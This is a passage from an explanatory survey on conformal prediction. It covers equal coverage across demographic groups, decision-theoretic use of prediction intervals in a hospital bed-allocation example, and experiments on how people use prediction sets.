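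In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in real records of German job seekers. They built models of the kind that employment offices use to forecast who will be unemployed for more than a year. Their data came from a 2 percent sample of German social-security records, covering about 1.8 million people. They trained the models on up to 25,000 cases from 2010 to 2014, calibrated them on 86,692 cases from 2015, and tested them on 89,710 from 2016. The outputs were prediction sets rather than numerical intervals, and in the main task each set contained "long-term", "not long-term" or both.

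Broden and colleagues tested how much the results depended on choices a developer might consider minor. They varied the type of model, the amount and years of training data, whether to put features on a common scale, which features to leave out, and whether to drop non-Germans from the training data. The combinations produced 900 systems. Each used a single pooled threshold with a 90 percent target, so nothing forced coverage to be equal across groups.

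| Group | Median coverage across the 900 systems |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.2% |
| Women | 91.0% |
| Non-Germans | 91.1% |
| Non-German men | 92.7% |
| Non-German women | 88.6% |

Coverage was above the target for women and for non-Germans, but below it for non-German women. Calibrating separately by sex and then by nationality would have corrected almost nothing. The gap at the median is small, but coverage varied much more between systems for the non-German groups than for women or for everyone.

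The average set contained 1.11 to 1.33 labels, depending on the system. This means that 11 to 33 percent of job seekers got both labels, which gives a caseworker no forecast. In a second task with three levels of risk, the average was 1.90 to 2.27 labels. Broden and colleagues fitted a regression to the results of the main task to find out which choices mattered. The regression's baseline system used logistic regression, scaled features and 1,000 training cases. Its sets averaged 1.15 labels, and its coverage for non-German women was 88.5 percent.

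| Change from the baseline | Average set size | Coverage for non-German women |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | −0.051 | −2.0 points |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | −0.043 | −1.9 points |
| Elastic net (a more constrained linear model) | +0.027 | +1.6 points |
| Features left unscaled | +0.047 | +2.8 points |
| Age left out | +0.011 | +0.6 points |
| 25,000 training cases | −0.051 | +0.1 points |

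Most choices that made the sets smaller also lowered coverage for non-German women. Broden and colleagues see a tension between reducing uncertainty and treating groups equally. A developer who picked the system with the smallest sets would probably choose a tree-based model, which would lower coverage for non-German women. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 25,000 cases was the exception, shrinking the sets as much as gradient boosting did without lowering this group's coverage. Dropping non-Germans from the training data changed their coverage by only about 0.1 points. The study covers one country and one kind of forecast, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other systems.

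### Guarantees for overlapping groups

If the hospital can list the overlapping groups it cares about, it doesn't have to calibrate every combination. Barber and colleagues suggest calculating a threshold for each group and giving each patient the largest one among their groups. A woman over 65 would get the larger of the thresholds for women and for over-65s. This is safe, but the intervals can be much wider than necessary.

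*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, has a more economical solution. It starts from the fact that exact conditional coverage is the same as the condition

E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{…} is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Each f is a way of weighting people by their features. If f is 1 for everyone, the condition is ordinary coverage. If f is 1 for women and 0 for men, it is coverage among women. Requiring the condition for every f is impossible, so the method requires it only for the groups on a chosen list and for weighted sums of them.

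To do this, the method gives each group a number of days, and a patient's threshold is the sum of the numbers for their groups. Quantile regression sets these numbers from the calibration errors and a guessed error for the new patient. For each possible length of stay, the method calculates the new patient's error, refits the regression with that error included, and keeps the length of stay if the error is within the fitted threshold. Including the guessed error treats the new patient exactly like the calibration patients, so the guarantee holds for small samples.

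For independent cases with continuous errors, coverage in each group G on the list is between 1 − α and

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) · P(G)).

The sexes, ethnic groups and age bands that made 40 combinations under Mondrian calibration make only 11 groups on this list. With 10,000 calibration cases, coverage would be between 90 and 91.1 percent for a group that makes up 10 percent of patients, and between 90 and 95.5 percent for a group that makes up 2 percent. With only 1,000 cases, the upper limit for the larger group is above 100 percent and therefore uninformative. Too many groups also make the method useless in the way the impossibility result predicts. Once the regression has more adjustable numbers than cases, it can fit every error exactly, and the interval becomes the whole number line.

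The coverage here is again an average over calibration samples. Jung and colleagues earlier used quantile regression without the extra guess. They proved a guarantee for the system in use, but their bound shrinks much more slowly as data are added. In simulations by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, Jung's method had noticeably low coverage when the number of adjustable terms was 5 to 10 percent of the number of cases.

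A related approach comes from multicalibration, a fairness standard that requires predictions to be right on average in each of many overlapping groups. *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) applies this idea to prediction intervals. Its algorithm starts with any lower limit for the outcome and searches for a group whose coverage is too far from the target. It shifts the limit for that group's members and repeats the search until none is left. Running it again for the upper limit gives a two-sided interval. Halving the permitted error can quadruple the number of rounds, and each round requires a search through all the groups, which may be difficult.

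The main weakness is how the algorithm measures error. It multiplies each group's coverage error by the group's share of the population and keeps the product below a tolerance. This protects minorities least, although they are often the reason for having a fairness standard. With a tolerance of 0.01, coverage can be off by at most 2 points in a group that makes up half the population, but by up to 20 points in a group that makes up 5 percent. A 90 percent interval could therefore have only 70 percent coverage in the smaller group. The hospital can protect small groups by lowering the tolerance, but then it needs more data and computation.

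### Groups chosen by the data

All of these methods need a list of groups. A hospital might instead want to find the groups that its model serves worst, but the rank argument no longer holds if the hospital chooses them from the calibration data. Two recent methods for prediction sets correct for this by making the sets larger.

Zhou and Sesia (2024) note in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* that the number of groups formed by combining sensitive attributes grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while a model may treat only a few groups badly. Their method adds each new case to the calibration data with each possible label. For each label, it leaves out one case at a time and records whether the prediction set for the left-out case misses that case's label. It then finds the attribute, such as sex or race, with the group that has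 the highest miss rate, and selects that attribute if the rate is clearly above the target.

The final set combines the ordinary prediction set with sets calibrated on the new person's group under each attribute the method selected. This makes up for using the same data twice. Coverage reaches the target among people who share the new person's value of the selected attribute, but Zhou and Sesia do not guarantee it for every sensitive group. The basic version selects at most one attribute, so it could not find the problem affecting white women and Black men, but an extension selects several.

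Xu and colleagues designed their method for that problem. They train a neural network to find the group with the lowest coverage among groups above a minimum size. The network can combine features, including continuous ones, in complicated ways. As in Zhou and Sesia's method, the final set combines the ordinary set with sets calibrated on the groups found. The minimum size matters because a search through many small groups will always find one that did badly by chance. The bound on the error in a group's measured coverage is proportional to 1/√(δN), where N is the number of calibration cases and δ is the group's share of them, so the bound doubles for a group a quarter of the size.

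These searches can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for, but they are harder to use as the basis for a public promise. An outsider can check a claim of 90 percent coverage for women, but the same claim about a group that the network selected means little until somebody describes the group.

### People with extreme outcomes

A group can also be defined by what eventually happens to its members, such as a long stay. A 60-day stay will usually fall outside the patient's interval, because narrow intervals cover the common outcomes and few extend that far. Even with 90 percent coverage in both A and B, coverage among long-stay patients may therefore be low, and it may differ between A and B.

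Wang and colleagues found such gaps in numerical intervals for salaries. They calibrated the intervals separately for men and women and sorted people into ten equal bands by actual salary. Coverage was 90 percent for each sex overall, but in the lowest band it was about 65 percent for men and 55 percent for women. In the highest band, men had the lower coverage.

Their alternative standard, equal opportunity of coverage, requires equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome, and the usual coverage for the whole population. To approximate it, they divide the calibration cases into bands by outcome and calculate a separate threshold for each group in each band. Because a new person's outcome is unknown, the method calculates an interval with each band's threshold, keeps only the part inside that band, and joins the parts together. The result can have gaps. Coverage can differ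 between bands, and the method chooses the coverage levels that give the narrowest intervals on average.

Wang and colleagues compared this with Romano and colleagues' equal-coverage method on the salary data and on medical-expenditure data. The "gap" below is the difference in coverage between the two groups within an outcome band, averaged over 20 bands.

| Data | Method | Gap | Average width | Coverage by group |
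|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Equal coverage | 4.97 points | 93,994 | Men 90.0%, women 90.0% |
| Salaries | Outcome bands | 3.05 points | 91,970 | Men 91.0%, women 89.6% |
| Medical use | Equal coverage | 6.54 points | 32.1 | White 89.9%, non-white 89.9% |
| Medical use | Outcome bands | 3.99 points | 23.1 | White 92.7%, non-white 88.5% |

The outcome bands reduced the gaps and the widths, but they created a difference of about 4 points between white and non-white people in the medical data. The method can also narrow its intervals by covering fewer people in the hardest bands to cover, as long as it does so equally in both groups, and the gap does not measure this loss of coverage. When Wang and colleagues instead required the same high coverage in every band, the average width in the medical data rose to 161, five times that of the equal-coverage method.

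Their Theorem 3.1 states that equal coverage and equal opportunity of coverage cannot both hold if the groups have different outcomes and coverage depends on the outcome. The proof works when the outcome has two values, but not for numerical outcomes in general. Suppose half of A's patients have short stays, a quarter medium and a quarter long, while a quarter of B's patients have short stays, half medium and a quarter long. If the intervals contain 95 percent of short and medium stays and 75 percent of long stays in both groups, then coverage is 90 percent in each group and both standards hold. Such an exact balance would be a coincidence, so a hospital should still expect to have to choose between the two standards.

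The choice also depends on how much data there is. Within a band, coverage can exceed its target by up to 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of calibration cases from that group and band. With 20 bands, A's 99 patients leave about five per band, so coverage can be up to 17 percentage points above target, and B's 19 patients are too few to put one in every band. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on both features and outcomes, but learning about long stays in B with any method requires data from some B patients who had them.

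Coverage among people with similar outcomes is useful for checking a system afterwards, when the hospital knows how long everybody stayed. On the day of the forecast, knowing that the intervals miss a quarter of long stays does not help the manager much with one patient, because the manager does not yet know whether that patient's stay will be long.

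## What a decision maker can do with an interval

On the day of the forecast, the hospital manager must either promise the bed to a surgical patient who needs it after day 12 or keep it reserved. Suppose the current patient is in group A and the screen shows "6 to 14 days, 90 percent". Whether this interval helps depends on what it implies for the choice and on what people do when they see it, which Romano and colleagues did not test.

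### Actions, losses and the value of a signal

Hullman and colleagues analyze such choices with statistical decision theory. A decision problem consists of possible outcomes, possible actions, and a loss for each pairing of action and outcome. The decision maker also sees a signal related to the outcome, such as an interval or a probability. An ideal decision maker knows how often each outcome occurs with each signal, uses this to calculate the probability of each outcome given the signal, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss.

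For the bed, suppose the losses are these:

| Action | Patient leaves by day 12 | Patient stays longer |
|---|---|---|
| Promise the bed | €0 | €4,000 (cancelled operation) |
| Reserve the bed | €1,000 (empty bed) | €0 |

If p is the probability that the patient stays longer than 12 days, promising the bed costs 4,000p euros on average and reserving it costs 1,000(1 − p). The two costs are equal at p = 0.2. The manager should reserve the bed if p is above this action point and promise it if p is below.

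The value of a signal V is the expected loss that it saves:

value = min_a E[L(a, S)] − E[min_a E[L(a, S) | V]],

where S is the outcome and L(a, S) is the loss from action a. The first term is the loss from the best single action for everybody, and the second is the loss when the action can depend on the signal.

Suppose 30 percent of patients stay longer than 12 days. Without a signal, the manager does best to reserve every bed, at an average loss of €700. Now suppose a model gives a calibrated probability of 10 percent to three-fifths of the patients and 60 percent to the rest. The manager promises the bed at 10 percent and reserves it at 60 percent. The average loss is €400 in both groups, so the signal is worth €300 per patient. If the two probabilities had been 25 and 37.5 percent, the manager would have reserved every bed anyway, and the signal would have been worth nothing for this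 decision, even though it is calibrated and distinguishes between patients.

Many experiments instead count how often people turned out to be right. Hullman and colleagues object that a good decision can turn out badly. A manager who promises a bed at a 5 percent risk has not made a mistake just because this patient stays for three weeks. Counting correct answers also treats an empty bed and a cancelled operation as equally bad.

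### What the interval leaves open

A calibrated probability is enough for a manager who wants the lowest average loss and has no other information. If 100 patients each have a calibrated 15 percent chance of staying longer than 12 days, promising all 100 beds costs about €60,000 and reserving them costs about €85,000, so the manager should promise them. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that if forecasts are calibrated, no rule based on the forecasts alone does better on average than acting as if they were correct.

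The manager cannot get the chance of a stay longer than 12 days from the interval. Even if 90 percent coverage held for this particular patient, which conformal prediction does not guarantee, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. For example, the interval covers both a patient who is certain to leave between days 6 and 12 and one who is certain to leave on day 13.

| Question about the stay | Chance implied by 90 percent coverage of 6 to 14 days | Decision at a 20 percent action point |
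|---|---|---|
| Longer than 4 days? | 90 to 100% | Reserve |
| Longer than 12 days? | 0 to 100% | Not settled |
| Longer than 20 days? | 0 to 10% | Promise |

The interval is enough to decide about day 20 only because the action point is above 10 percent. If a cancelled operation cost €19,000, the action point would be 5 percent, and knowing that the chance is at most 10 percent would not be enough. For a patient in B, an interval of 1 to 19 days is not enough to make any decision that depends on a day inside that range.

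The manager could learn more from the hospital's records. If 15 percent of past patients with the interval "6 to 14 days" stayed longer than 12 days, a new patient with that interval has a 15 percent chance of doing so, and the manager can promise the bed. Hullman and colleagues use a decision maker with such records as a benchmark for the best use of prediction sets alone. But this manager relies on the 15 percent from the records and does not directly use the 90 percent on the screen.

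### Ways of using a set or an interval

Without such records, people have to decide for themselves how to act on a range. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies for prediction sets, and with small changes these also work for intervals.

A decision maker can use the set to verify an existing opinion. They keep their own relative probabilities inside the set but scale them to add up to 90 percent, and scale the probabilities outside it to add up to 10 percent. Suppose the manager's experience suggests these probabilities before seeing the interval:

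| Length of stay | Before seeing the interval | After |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 days | 16% | 4% |
| 6 to 12 days | 54% | 81% |
| Over 12 and up to 14 days | 6% | 9% |
| Over 14 days | 24% | 6% |

The chance of staying longer than 12 days falls from 30 to 15 percent, and the manager promises the bed. This change in the probability is not a correct Bayesian update. A correct update would use how often patients with each length of stay get this particular interval, which cannot be worked out from the 90 percent figure.

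Other strategies use the interval to restrict what the decision maker considers. One is to treat every value in the interval as equally likely and ignore everything outside it. The last two of the eight days between day 6 and day 14 then have a quarter of the probability, so the manager reserves the bed. A busy manager might instead save effort by considering only differences within the interval, such as reasons why this patient might leave on day 13 rather than day 11. The most cautious strategy is to compare the worst outcome of each option within the interval. Promising could cost €4,000 and reserving at most €1,000, so the manager again reserves the bed.

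Three managers with the same costs and the same interval could reach different decisions, and they could not tell from the interval alone which of them is right.

### The case for guarding against the worst case

Kiyani and colleagues make the best theoretical case for prediction sets. Their decision maker wants a guarantee rather than a good average. With each action a(x) comes a promised minimum utility ν(x), where higher utility is better, and the promise must hold in at least 1 − α of cases. The aim is to

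maximize E[ν(X)] subject to P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

In the bed example, the manager states a maximum loss with every decision. The actual loss must stay within that maximum for 90 percent of patients, and the manager wants the stated maximums to be low on average. This is a version of "value at risk", a standard measure in finance.

Their Proposition 2.2 concerns a decision maker who sees only the prediction set and knows only that its marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, with α below 0.5. The rule that does best under the least favorable population consistent with that coverage is to choose the action whose worst loss within the set is smallest. If the outcome is in the set 90 percent of the time, the loss will be no greater than that worst loss at least 90 percent of the time. Without knowing where in the set outcomes tend to fall, the decision maker cannot guarantee a tighter limit.

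Theorem 2.3 shows that even a decision maker who has the same aim but knows the full probability distribution loses nothing by working from a set, provided that the set is designed for the decision. Suppose this patient has a 5 percent chance of staying longer than 12 days. A set designed for the bed decision could be "12 days or fewer", which has 95 percent coverage for this patient and lets the manager promise the bed with a stated maximum loss of zero. The interval "6 to 14 days" could also have at least 90 percent coverage, but it includes stays of 13 and 14 days, so a manager following the cautious rule would reserve the bed.

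The theorem therefore supports sets built around the losses, not every interval with 90 percent coverage. Kiyani and colleagues give an algorithm that builds such sets from any model's estimated probabilities and adjusts one number on the calibration data. The sets have the usual coverage guarantee under exchangeability. However, the designer has to know the losses in advance, and a hospital that uses the same forecast for beds and staffing would need two sets. The method can also guarantee coverage within each of several groups, including overlapping ones, so it is compatible with equal coverage.

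The result does not extend to minimizing average loss. For the patient with a 5 percent chance of a long stay, promising the bed costs €200 on average and reserving it costs €950. A manager who follows the worst-case rule with the ordinary interval reserves the bed and pays nearly five times as much on average. The rule may be reasonable for a doctor choosing a drug with a possibly fatal side effect, but a manager who makes hundreds of bed decisions a year will probably care more about the average. The guarantee also puts no limit on losses in the remaining 10 percent of cases, whereas expected shortfall takes the worst losses into account by averaging them.

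### When the decision maker knows more than the model

Hospitals often keep people in charge because a person may know something that is not in the data. Suppose the model gives this patient a calibrated 15 percent chance of staying longer than 12 days. A nurse then tells the manager that the patient's rehabilitation clinic has no place before day 15. The 15 percent figure is right on average for patients with the same forecast but wrong for this one, and the manager would make a worse decision by following it. The interval has the same problem, because its 90 percent coverage is an average over patients with and without such news.

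A probability at least gives the manager starting odds. The manager can multiply odds of 15 to 85 by how much more common the news is among patients who stay longer than 12 days than among other patients. If it is ten times as common, the odds become 150 to 85, a probability of about 64 percent, and the manager reserves the bed. This calculation assumes that the news adds to the model's information rather than repeating it. An interval gives no starting odds, so the manager has to guess both the odds and the effect of the news.

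Hullman and colleagues argue that the ideal forecast would be calibrated given both the model's prediction and the person's own. A hospital could work toward this by recording what managers expect before they see the model's prediction and checking whether their expectations add information to it. If they don't, following the model probably gives the best average results. Many studies have found that statistical models tend to beat human judgment when both have the same information. At the other extreme, someone who already knows exactly how the patient's features relate to the outcome learns nothing from a prediction set. Intervals are most likely to help people in between, who have information the model lacks but are not good at using the rest of the data.

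### Experiments with prediction sets

The largest experiments with people used sets of labels. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The sets varied in size, but the researchers matched their coverage to that of the three-label lists.

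People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized difference. Compared with no help, conformal sets improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with three labels. People did not consistently answer faster.

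Some of this benefit probably came from sets that contained only one label and so worked like ordinary recommendations. When Cresswell and colleagues gave another 50 people larger sets in the emotion task, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. Fewer of the larger sets had a single label, and people found single-label cases easiest. In two of the three tasks, the model alone would have done better than people with its help. Its top label was right 67.2 percent of the time in the emotion task.

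Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, used a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. They recruited 600 people and analyzed responses from 599, each of whom labeled 16 images. One group saw no prediction, and the others saw the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a prediction set meant to include the correct label 95 percent of the time. The top-label and ten-label displays included the model's confidence scores, but the sets did not. Some images were similar to those in the calibration data, and others had heavy blur, snow or frost added.

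Overall accuracy was 41 percent without a forecast, 63 percent with one label, 64 percent with ten labels and 66 percent with sets. The small overall advantage of sets hides large differences between types of image:

| Images | Average set size | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
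| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets helped most on hard images and did worst on easy altered ones, where the top label was always right and every other label in the set was therefore wrong. On ordinary hard images with larger sets, averaging about 51 labels, people with sets were right only 52.8 percent of the time. On altered hard images with sets of about 91 labels, people without any forecast did as well as people with sets, at 52.2 percent. These sets still contained the true label 90 percent of the time, so the results do not show what happens when coverage fails.

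People in this experiment used more than one of the strategies that Hullman and colleagues describe. About 39 percent of those with sets said they looked at the labels first and then judged them, and about 23 percent said they formed their own opinion first and then checked it against the set. When people with sets mislabeled an ordinary image, the set still contained the right label about 60 percent of the time.

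A designer could respond by requiring people to choose from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who made 194,407 predictions about images from 16 categories. In the strict version people had to pick a label from the set, and in the lenient version they could also choose "Other" and name a different label. The strict version gave higher accuracy at every coverage level that worked reasonably well. People alone were right 76.0 percent of the time and the model 84.8 percent.

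*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people are restricted to the set because their performance would otherwise depend on knowing when to choose an answer outside it. But the restriction also guarantees a wrong answer whenever the set misses the true label, even if the person knows better. This does little harm in a task where the images are the only evidence and the model is more accurate than the people. But if a hospital manager has news from the rehabilitation clinic, a system that ruled out stays longer than 14 days would prevent the manager from using knowledge that the hospital wants the manager to use.

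None of these experiments treated some mistakes as worse than others, so they are evidence that sets can improve recognition, but not that sets help a manager weigh an empty bed against a cancelled operation. Hullman and colleagues note that the effects in such studies are often only a few percentage points.

### Experiments with numerical intervals

*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments in which people used weather forecasts to estimate temperatures and decide whether to take precautions. People who saw a numerical interval were better at recognizing unreliable forecasts, expected a narrower range of outcomes, and were more decisive than people who saw a single forecast. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) found that the advantage extended beyond college students to a wide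 range of users, regardless of education.

People who see only "10 degrees" know that the forecast could be wrong, but they have to guess by how much. The narrower expectations suggest that an interval can correct a guess that is too pessimistic. These studies support Romano and colleagues' claim that an interval can be better than a forecast alone. However, weather is a favorable case because people see forecasts and outcomes every day, whereas a hospital manager may not find out for weeks whether an interval was right.

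A small hospital study had much less encouraging results. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. The prototype forecast the demand for care and staff absences over the next 30 days. Everybody used one version with a single line and one with a shaded band for the 95 percent interval, in varying order. They then used a third version that added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what happened. A note explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

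The accuracy scores below range from 0 to 1 and fall when people name wrong days or miss correct ones. Confidence is measured on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Line only | With band | With band and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Which days have the lowest demand? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| On which days is the demand forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
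| On which days is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

People often looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. One participant chose a day as the most uncertain because the band peaked there. Some confused the band with the forecast itself, and the explanatory note did not fix these errors. Some people who understood the band still did not know what to do about it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

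Lower confidence would be an improvement if the planners had been too confident before, but the study cannot show whether they were. Confidence was not significantly related to performance, and participants could already identify the days that needed action almost perfectly because the prototype highlighted them. The researchers also drew the intervals by hand to suit the questions, so the study tests how people read intervals, not whether conformal intervals improve schedules. The study is evidence that trained staff can misread an interval, but with 16 participants it is weaker evidence of how often they do.

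Rollwagen and colleagues contrast their results with earlier studies in which people understood intervals without an explanation and became more confident. They also describe a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues in which 17 people without special training predicted house prices. Information about the model's uncertainty made them think more analytically and rely less blindly on the model. The effect of showing uncertainty probably depends a great deal on the display and the setting.

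People also misunderstand what an interval is. Joslyn and Savelli's *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes a "deterministic construal error", in which people do not realize that a graphic shows uncertainty. A manager who makes this error might read "6 to 14 days" as a minimum and maximum stay set by the doctors. Specialists make mistakes too, and Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers call conformal intervals "personalized", as if the 90 percent applied to each patient. Better graphics might prevent some of these errors, but a manager who reads the interval correctly still does not know the chance that the patient will stay longer than 12 days.

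### Other ways to show the same forecast

The hospital can answer the manager's question by estimating that chance from the same calibration data. Suppose 15 of the 99 past patients in A stayed more than two days longer than forecast. If the new patient is exchangeable with them, the chance that this patient does the same is about 15 percent. With a forecast of 10 days, that means a stay longer than 12 days. Like the interval's coverage, this chance is an average over everybody in A, so the hospital should check whether it holds for patients with similar forecasts.

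| Display | What the manager learns about a stay longer than 12 days |
|---|---|
| "6 to 14 days, 90 percent" | The chance is between 0 and 100% |
| "15 percent chance of more than 12 days" | The chance is 15%, so promise the bed |
| "Half leave by day 10, 75 percent by day 11, 90 percent by day 13" | The chance is between 10 and 25% |
| A curve with the chance of staying past each day | The chance is 15%, and the curve also covers other days |

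The three percentiles narrow the possible range a great deal, to between 10 and 25 percent, but the action point of 20 percent lies inside that range, so the manager still cannot decide. The manager needs the 80th percentile. If 80 percent of such patients leave by the middle of day 12, at most 20 percent stay longer, and promising the bed costs no more on average than reserving it. A single percentile can therefore replace the probability, but which percentile the manager needs depends on the costs. At an action point of 5 percent, it would be the 95th.

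A full distribution works for any day and any costs, including losses that grow with each extra day, which a probability for one threshold cannot handle. Kiyani and colleagues mention conformal predictive distributions, which Vovk and others developed. These are related to conformal intervals and suit people who want to minimize average loss. But a full curve gives the manager more to misread, and it has to be accurate at many points, whereas a probability for day 12 only has to be calibrated for one yes-or-no question.

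Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that a numerical statement such as "30% chance" helps people tell which situations call for precautions, and recommends matching the format to the decision. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin-cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which expressing the model's uncertainty as a frequency helped people rely on the model more appropriately. For the bed, a frequency might be "15 of 100 similar patients stay longer than 12 days".

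Intervals may still help people who round probabilities. A manager who treats 15 percent as "it won't happen" would promise the bed even if a cancelled operation cost €19,000, although reserving it would then be much cheaper on average. Seeing that the interval extends to day 14 might prevent this mistake. Hullman and colleagues suggest that sets might make alternatives more concrete, but they do not test this.

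Each new question also needs its own threshold probability. The manager asks about day 12, but the patient's family may want to know about day 8, and the staff planner about next week. Hullman and colleagues suggest letting experts query a system for the outcomes that matter to them. The screen could show "6 to 14 days" to everyone and let the manager type in "12" to get the 15 percent probability.

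## Equal coverage, unequal widths and who benefits

Prediction intervals and sets can help decision makers on average but help more with one group's cases than with another's. In the hospital example, separate calibration gave a patient in A an interval of 6 to 14 days and a patient in B an interval of 1 to 19 days. Both intervals have 90 percent coverage, but A's is much more useful for planning. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, studied this problem with prediction sets and 600 people. They found that sets with equal coverage helped groups less evenly than sets with pooled calibration, and recommend making the sets equally large across groups instead.

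### Why equal coverage makes sizes unequal

With a fixed model and a fixed measure of error, the hospital controls each group's intervals only through that group's threshold. Raising the threshold increases both coverage and width, so the hospital can choose B's coverage or B's width but not both. Replacing a pooled threshold of 5 days with separate calibration raised B's coverage to the target but widened B's intervals from 10 days to 18.

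For prediction sets, the threshold determines how many labels are included. If one group's cases are easier to predict, pooled calibration tends to cover that group too often and the harder group too rarely. To equalize coverage, the designer has to add labels to the harder group's sets and remove labels from the easier group's. This widens the gap in size if the harder group's sets were already at least as large. The gap can also shrink. If the model is underconfident about one group, pooled calibration gives that group sets that are too large, and calibrating each group separately makes them smaller.

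More calibration data does not remove the conflict. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Fadnavis, 2026) proves this for numerical intervals under a linear model in which errors vary more for people with unusual features. Intervals of constant width cover typical people too often and unusual people too rarely, however large the sample. The same happens with groups. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and their errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 3 days in A and 6 days in B. A constant threshold of about 7.9 days gives 90 percent coverage overall, but 99 percent in A and 81 percent in B. Reaching 90 percent in both groups requires thresholds of about 4.9 days for A and 9.9 days for B.

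Fadnavis proposes widening the intervals for people with unusual features and narrowing the rest, which under the same assumptions leaves the average width almost unchanged. A minority whose members look unusual in the training data would get wider intervals. Recalibrating the same model cannot reduce its errors, but better features or more training data for B could.

### Equal procedure and equal outcome

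Cresswell and colleagues distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns how a system treats people, from substantive fairness, which concerns what happens to them. Equal coverage is procedural because it describes the prediction sets and not the decisions people make with them. Equal set size is procedural too, so both need evidence that they lead to fair outcomes.

The outcome they chose is the gain in accuracy. For a type of set t and a group a,

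gain(t, a) = accuracy on a's cases with the sets − accuracy on a's cases without help.

Disparate impact is the largest difference in this gain between any two groups. It is zero if the sets help equally with every group's cases.

This measure ignores the remaining gap in accuracy. Suppose people without help judge 90 percent of A's cases correctly and 60 percent of B's, and that sets raise these figures to 92 and 80 percent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 12, but the disparate impact is 18 points because B gained more. Sets that added 5 points in each group, or none in either, would have no disparate impact and would leave the 30-point gap in place.

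### The trial with 600 people

Cresswell and colleagues preregistered a randomized trial with three labeling tasks. The groups consisted of the people in the photos, biographies and recordings, not the participants who judged them.

| Task | What participants judged | Choices | Groups | Model's accuracy | Largest accuracy gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Occupation of a person in a photo shown for one second | 20 | Younger, middle, older, unknown age | 70.0% | 22.2 points |
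| Biographies | Occupation, from up to 400 characters of text | 10 | Women, men | 78.9% | 2.7 points |
| Speech | Emotion in a recording of about four seconds | 8 | Women, men | 71.1% | 7.8 points |

Each task had four arms of 50 people. One arm worked without help, one saw sets with a single pooled threshold, and one saw sets calibrated separately for each group. The last arm saw "average-k" sets, which contain every label whose model score exceeds a cutoff and have no conformal guarantee. The cutoff fixes the average number of labels, k, and the researchers picked the k that gave about 90 percent coverage.

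Each participant did 20 practice trials and then 50 that counted, giving 30,000 answers in total. Participants who were shown prediction sets also saw the expected coverage but not the model's scores. They learned the correct answer after each trial and earned a small bonus each time they were right.

For the main analysis, the researchers compared odds. If people answer correctly with probability p, their odds are p/(1 − p). The odds ratio for a group divides the odds with sets by the odds without help:

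OR(t, a) = [p(t, a)/(1 − p(t, a))] / [p(none, a)/(1 − p(none, a))].

An increase in accuracy from 60 to 68 percent raises the odds from 1.5 to about 2.1, an odds ratio of about 1.4. The ratio of odds ratios then compares the group that benefited most with the group that benefited least:

ratio(t) = max over groups a and b of OR(t, a)/OR(t, b).

A ratio of 1, the lowest possible value, means that every group benefited equally. The researchers estimated the probabilities with a regression that accounts for several answers from the same person and for the difficulty of each case.

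| Task | Sets | Coverage gap | Size gap (labels) | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Pooled | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Images | By group | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Images | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Pooled | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | By group | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
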